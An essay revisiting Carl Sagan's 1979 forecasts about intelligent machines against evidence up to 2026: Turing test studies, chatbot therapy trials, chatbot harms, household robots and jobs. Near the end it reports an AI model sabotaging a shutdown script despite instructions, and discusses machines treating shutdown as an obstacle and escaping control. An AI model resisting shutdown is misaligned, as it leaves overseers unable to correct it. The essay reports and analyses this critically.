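A machine passed the Turing test about half a century after Sagan said none could. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran Turing's version of the test with 284 participants and 1,023 games. Each interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a program at the same time for up to five minutes, then had to pick the human. A second experiment gave 205 people fifteen minutes per game. Some models had instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used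 slang. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the program for the human.

| Program | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5, playing a character | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1, playing a character | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, no character | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, no character | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
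| GPT-4o, no character | 21% | not tested |

A program that nobody could tell from a person would score 50 percent. GPT-4.5 beat the real people in almost three games out of four, so Sagan's joke about humans failing Turing's test now fits an actual result. ELIZA's low scores show that interrogators were not just guessing, although some chose it because they thought an AI would never be so rude.

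Passing the Turing test is weaker evidence of intelligence than Sagan assumed. Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. GPT-4.5's score fell by half without the character, though it knew just as much. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. These results don't suggest that the models are unintelligent. A current one would have no trouble with Turing's questions about the sonnet, but there are now better ways to show intelligence than convincing a stranger that it is human.

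The results also depend on what people expect of machines. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a test in Finnish because they expected ChatGPT 5.2 to do worse in a language with less training data. Judges correctly identified the human in 47 percent of 36 games, mistook the model for the human in 44 percent and were undecided in the rest. In 23 interim assessments, judges took colloquial Finnish as the sign of a human, and they were right in two of them. The sample is small, so the judges' true accuracy could be as high as two in three.

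Speech was still harder to fake in early 2026. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested spoken conversation, and human judges classified about 73 percent of the dialogues correctly. The best of nine AI models used as judges classified 63 percent correctly.

### Trials of AI therapy

Sagan wanted his computer therapist to be "tested", and researchers have begun to do this properly. In 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth reported a prominent trial of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. *The Digital Mirror*, a 2026 review, calls the trial very relevant. About half the participants used a generative chatbot called Therabot for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list. Symptoms of depression fell by about 0.85 standard deviations more in the Therabot group, and anxiety by about 0.8. These are large effects, but staff monitored the chatbot's messages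 and could step in, which would not happen in the booths Sagan imagined.

Kuta and colleagues found less benefit in a three-week study of 147 adults, none of them in psychiatric treatment. One group used a chatbot built for a structured talking therapy, another talked to ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and a third got neither. On the main depression questionnaire, the therapy chatbot group did better than the third group by 0.47 standard deviations, and the ChatGPT group did better by 0.44. Neither chatbot produced a significant change in anxiety, general well-being, or a second depression scale. Only 39 percent of the therapy chatbot group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62 percent of the ChatGPT group.

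The near-tie weakens the case for selling a specialized therapy program. It could mean that a good general model already responds reasonably well to people's troubles, or that people feel a little better after describing their troubles to almost anything, including ELIZA. A comparison with doing nothing can't show which explanation is right, and the trial had no group with a human therapist.

Pooled results are similar. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a review from November 2026, combined ten studies with 1,301 participants and found that depression fell by 0.40 standard deviations more in the chatbot groups than in the control groups. For anxiety, eight studies with 1,161 participants showed practically no effect. The review is fairly good evidence against Weizenbaum's claim that a program without empathy cannot help, at least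 for depression over a few weeks. It provides little evidence about severe illness or effects after a year.

### Harm, law and the sale of conversations

Testing a program once does not settle whether it is safe. In 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew a chatbot called Tessa after it gave users dieting advice. Researchers had tested a version of Tessa with prewritten answers in a randomized trial, but the company that ran it had since added generative features. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. Trials can miss such cases because they are short and relatively small, and often exclude people at high risk.

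Some US states have since passed laws close to Weizenbaum's position. An August 2025 Illinois law bars AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, but lets licensed therapists use it for administrative work. Nevada passed similar restrictions. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are not human, and generally bars their operators from selling what users type.

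The sale of users' conversations became a practical concern when Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. TechSpot reported in November that 42 attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. According to the company's announcement, the buyer will receive user data along with the service, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

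Character.AI sold companionship rather than therapy, but people confide in companions too. Sagan's condition of confidentiality is therefore only partly met. A company can manage the technical side by encrypting or deleting conversations. But its promise of privacy also has to bind the company's next owner, whereas a human therapist's duty of confidentiality does not pass to a buyer.

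## The forecasts for daily life and the risks the essay leaves out

Sagan measures the progress of machines by comparing them with animals. He rates Viking "about as intelligent as a dragonfly" and expects spacecraft computers to become as intelligent as a crocodile, then a squirrel and, "in the not very remote future", a dog. He also expects related machines to clean houses, collect garbage and mine the seabed.

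### From dragonfly to dog

The comparison assumes that intelligence is a single quantity and that machines will acquire it in the order it evolved. The first assumption already fails for Viking, because nobody has a way to add up a lander's abilities and an insect's and show that the totals are equal. A dragonfly catches most of the insects it chases in midair, while a Viking lander couldn't move from its spot. But the lander could analyze the chemistry of Martian soil, which no insect can do, and it could draw on human intelligence by radio, as Sagan points out.

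The second assumption matters more because it predicts that machines will see and move like a dog before they do anything that only humans can do. Instead, by 2026 AI models wrote fluent prose and proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, but robots still could not reliably tidy a house they had never seen.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, offered an explanation in *Mind Children* (1988). It was fairly easy, he noted, to make a computer play checkers or do well on an intelligence test, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move. Animals have been evolving to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so they do both superbly and without apparent effort. Abstract reasoning is so recent that people are still rather bad at it, so it looks impressive and is easier for a computer to match.

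In *robotics* (2003), an article for Encyclopædia Britannica, Moravec nevertheless predicted his own sequence of general-purpose robots, with the mind of a lizard around 2020, a mouse within another ten years, a monkey by 2040 and a human before 2050. He put the ability to generalize last because he thought a program's symbols meant nothing without a robot that could connect them to physical things. Lizard-level robots were late, and abstract reasoning came before robots reached the level of a mouse or a monkey.

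Tests from late 2026 show that AI models still have trouble with visual perception. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested 24 models on 522 visual tasks and attributed 53 percent of 8,573 failures to visual perception and only 5 percent to abstract reasoning. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive versions of the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. The models clicked where they aimed, but misjudging depth was the leading cause of failure for every model. They also misread the results of their own actions, which would be a serious problem for a robot.

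These percentages describe the mix of errors, not how many there were. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the *TuringSpace* puzzles in about 74 percent of its attempts. In *FlowBench* (2026), it scored 85.6 percent on questions about which objects were near others, and people scored 71.3 percent, though the model and the people answered different subsets of the questions. But *HumanSightBench* (2026) found that eight models all failed 62 percent of its counting items in three attempts. Current models see better than people in some respects and worse in others, which is one more reason to doubt that a single scale exists.

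None of these tests involved a body, so the best evidence on movement is commercial use. Boston Dynamics began selling Spot, a four-legged robot that climbs stairs, in 2020. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) found that robots were already delivering food in several cities and inspecting remote sites, while most robots that handle objects were still in the lab. A dog is a poor benchmark for handling objects, because it can't do tasks like folding a towel.

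### How the forecasts turned out

| Forecast in the essay | Sagan's timing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Household machines with one function | "on the horizon" | On sale since the early 2000s |
| All-purpose robot butler | "many decades off" | Still unreliable at simple chores in 2026 |
| Seabed mining machines | Possible with 1970s technology | Tested, but no commercial mining by 2025 |
| Automated garbage collection | None given | Common, but with a human driver |
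| New work for displaced people | Within a generation | True of the workforce, less so of individuals |

Sagan saw no reason for a single-purpose household robot to look more human than a vacuum cleaner. The first household robot to sell in large numbers was a vacuum cleaner. Electrolux introduced one in 2001, and the American company iRobot followed with the Roomba in 2002. They arrived more than twenty years after the book, so Sagan was optimistic to describe such robots as "on the horizon". Rivière and Denain put the market for cleaning and lawn-mowing robots at $10 billion.

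The Roomba needed less intelligence than Sagan expected. Moravec describes it as having "a fraction of the wits of a beetle" and relying on simple behaviors, such as spiraling over open floor, bouncing along edges and backing away from drops. The Roomba also gives some support to Sagan's claim that intelligent machines would be a legitimate spinoff of the space program, because Colin Angle, a founder of its maker, iRobot, had earlier worked at JPL on small experimental rovers that led to Sojourner.

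Sagan thought domestic robots would come easily because tasks "ranging from bartending to floor washing" take little intellect, though plenty of stamina and patience. He was roughly right about floor washing, but a bartender has to pick up wet glasses of many shapes without breaking them, and Moravec argued that people underrate this kind of skill. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) makes the same point about NEO, a humanoid home robot from the company 1X. NEO's hands can sense touch and control their force, but it still can't do everyday chores reliably on its own.

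The essay's best forecast was that a robot butler was "many decades off." By 2026 there were some impressive demonstrations. Ngo (2026), in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*, describes a robot that unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, using 61 actions and no human help. Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* shows two robots tidying a bedroom together in under two minutes. But a company can choose which demonstrations to publish, and it is much easier for a robot to work in a familiar kitchen than in a stranger's.

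Figure's September 2026 trial in 30 unfamiliar homes is more informative. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and an attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. They succeeded 56 percent of the time, according to Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026). At that rate, a robot given two independent chores would finish both less than a third of the time. Rivière and Denain think a robot that did laundry and cleaning with more than 90 percent reliability could find a large market even at about $20,000.

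The same trial suggests that Moravec's explanation is incomplete. A version of the model trained without Figure's dataset of human behavior reached only 9 percent, so robots may have lagged partly because the internet is full of text but has no comparable record of what people do with their hands. If so, the gap could close much faster than an evolutionary explanation implies, though the numbers come from the company selling the robot.

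NEO was on sale for about $20,000, but Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) reports that an operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled it. Sagan imagined a similar arrangement, with an operator in Manila wearing a wired suit to control a robot on the ocean floor. Remote control is a reasonable way to start with household robots, since the operator can deal with whatever the robot can't, but it also lets a stranger see inside the house. Sagan raised confidentiality for computer therapists but not for household robots.

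**Seabed mining.** Sagan wrote that machines for finding and mining minerals on the ocean floor would pay for the whole space program many times over. The technology was plausible. In a 1978 test, a consortium pumped hundreds of tonnes of manganese nodules, potato-sized lumps of metal ore, from the Pacific floor. The Metals Company raised about 3,000 tonnes in another test in 2022, but no company had begun commercial mining by 2025.

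The obstacles to mining the nodules were mostly metal prices, disputes over who may mine international waters, and damage to life on the seabed. Sagan suggested that "vast manganese fountains" sometimes formed the nodules, but they typically grow a few millimeters in a million years, so mined nodules would not grow back in time for the animals that live on them. Sagan also mentions offshore oil, and the forecast was more accurate there, since remotely operated underwater vehicles are routine in that industry.

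Sagan reports that garbage collectors in Anchorage and other cities had won salaries of about $20,000 a year by the early 1970s, and suggests that such costs might justify automation. That is roughly $150,000 in today's money, about three times what a typical American collector earns now, so the example exaggerates the financial pressure to automate. Automation came anyway, in the form of trucks with a mechanical arm that lifts and empties each bin while the driver stays in the cab. Scottsdale, Arizona, was already experimenting with automated collection around 1970.

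This worked because cities gave every household the same bin, so the arm didn't need much intelligence. Similarly, Rivière and Denain note that warehouse robots reliably handle thousands of kinds of objects because the owner can design the building around the robots. Sagan expected machines to become intelligent enough for the world as it is, but in many cases it has been cheaper to simplify their surroundings. Homes are hard for robots partly because people won't rearrange them to suit a machine.

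### Jobs over a generation

Sagan says that society must find new work for people displaced by robots, but that this "should not be too difficult" over a human generation, particularly with better education. The United States did add enough jobs in total, with employment rising from about 99 million in 1979 to more than 160 million in 2025.

But a generation is most of a working life, so the forecast can be right about the workforce as a whole and still wrong about the people who lose their jobs. Economists Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan studied long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost jobs at struggling firms in the 1980s. In a 1993 paper, they found that some five years later these workers were still earning about 25 percent less than they would have if they had kept their jobs. Robots did not cause most of those job losses, but workers replaced by robots would lose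 a similar share of their earnings.

The NASA Study Group was even less worried about jobs than Sagan. In its discussion of society, it adopted the conclusions of Herbert Simon, an economist and artificial intelligence pioneer, from *The New Science of Management Decision* (1977). Simon found little evidence that automation had made workers more alienated, and expected it to move people out of the least satisfying occupations. He also argued that any level of technology is compatible with any level of employment, including full employment.

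That last claim is only that full employment is possible, which leaves open whether it will happen and what the jobs will pay. Simon's evidence also came from the factory and office automation of the time. It is a weak guide to a world with the machines he had predicted in 1965, which within twenty years would be able to do any work a man can do.

### Is prejudice the main obstacle?

After a few lines on jobs, Sagan writes that the main obstacle to intelligent machines is a "quiet feeling" that there is something threatening or inhuman about them. This is the "speciesism" the essay described earlier, and Sagan writes that in many respects our survival as a species depends on overcoming it.

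Japan offers a rough test of whether prejudice was the main obstacle to robot servants. Moravec reports that Japanese researchers and the public were especially fond of humanoid robots. He traces this partly to a popular postwar comic about a robot boy, and partly to religious traditions in which a manufactured object can have a spirit. If prejudice were the main obstacle, Japan should have had robot servants long before anyone else. Honda spent about $100 million developing Asimo, a humanoid that could climb stairs and shake hands, but in 2003 it could do no useful work and ran down its battery in half an hour.

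Moravec attributes Japan's world lead in factory robots by the late 1980s to an aging population and the prospect of a labor shortage, so that lead may not support Sagan's case. Western customers bought robot vacuum cleaners once these were cheap and worked tolerably well. Home robot developers point to a technical obstacle. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) calls the biggest challenge in robotics "generalization", meaning the ability to do even a simple task correctly in a new place or with new objects.

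Some people object on principle. Weizenbaum, for example, objected to computer therapists because of what he argued a patient needs from another person, and calling his objection a prejudice does not answer that argument.

### The pacemaker

Sagan expects people to get used to intelligent machines as they have to pacemakers. He describes a pacemaker that senses the heartbeat and stimulates the heart only at "the slightest hint of fibrillation", and he can't imagine a wearer resenting its intelligence. The medical detail is wrong, because a pacemaker of that kind stimulates the heart when it beats too slowly or misses a beat. Stopping fibrillation takes a defibrillator, which surgeons first implanted in a patient in 1980, the year after the book appeared.

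The larger difficulty is that wearers accept a pacemaker because it does so little. It has one fixed task, doctors know in advance nearly everything it can do, and it makes no plans that an adjustment could disrupt. None of this is true of what Sagan calls "much more intelligent and sophisticated machines". A machine that can choose how to reach a goal may choose a way its owner would forbid. If it can also plan ahead, it may treat being switched off as an obstacle, because it couldn't then finish the job.

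There is some evidence of this behavior. In May 2025, Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 test runs, despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. The test was artificial, and the model may have learned in training to get past anything that stopped it from completing a task, which wouldn't require a fear of death. But people cannot correct a machine that gets past its off switch, whatever the cause.

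Even pacemakers needed protection from misuse. Doctors disabled the wireless function of US Vice President Dick Cheney's heart implant in 2007 in case an assassin tried to use it, and in 2017 some 465,000 American patients had pacemakers that needed a security update. The device's task remained narrow, but wearers also had to trust whoever could send it commands. The book version of the essay omits the magazine version's closing warning about misuse. It discusses displaced workers and patients' privacy, but not machines that serve bad ends or resist correction.

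### Machines that design better machines

These worries predate 1979. In a 1960 article in *Science*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure they gave it the purpose they really wanted. Sagan describes such a machine when he argues for self-controlled spacecraft. A probe far from Earth must act before anyone can reply, so an order to stop may arrive too late.

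I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War, went further in a 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

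The explosion is the weak step in the argument, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last, and progress could then slow down even with better designers. But the condition about control doesn't depend on speed, since a machine that surpasses people at everything would be hard to control even if it took a century to arrive.

Sagan had good reason to know the popular version of this problem, because he had advised Stanley Kubrick on how to portray aliens in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Good had advised Kubrick about computers. In the film, the spacecraft's computer, HAL, kills most of the crew and tries to stop the last astronaut from disconnecting it. Sagan's essay doesn't mention HAL, though readers might expect an essay about public distrust of intelligent machines in space to do so, if only to explain why HAL was a bad guide.

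Sagan came closer to Good's argument fifteen years later. Sagan (1994), in *Pale Blue Dot*, lists what computers could already do, from beating champions at checkers to piloting spacecraft, and ends by asking, "What happens when smart machines are able to manufacture smarter machines?" The next paragraph moves on to cosmology. The question appears in a chapter about discoveries that have deflated human vanity, and Sagan presents machine intelligence as another of these. The 1979 essay has the same theme, which may explain the omission, since someone used to seeing fear of machines as wounded pride could easily overlook fears with a better basis.

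The essay is mostly about near-term machines with narrow abilities, and a magazine article did not have to cover every possible future. A rover that avoids boulders or a robot that washes floors will not design its successor. The most intelligent robot Sagan considers is on the level of a dog. But even a dog is intelligent enough to disobey, and people manage dogs with training, leashes and laws as well as affection.

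The ladder also made the omission look safer than it was. If machines had to match a crocodile, then a squirrel, then a dog, people would have had plenty of warning before one could do an engineer's work. But the order turned out differently, and AI models were writing software and helping to design new AI models while home robots were still failing to make a bed.
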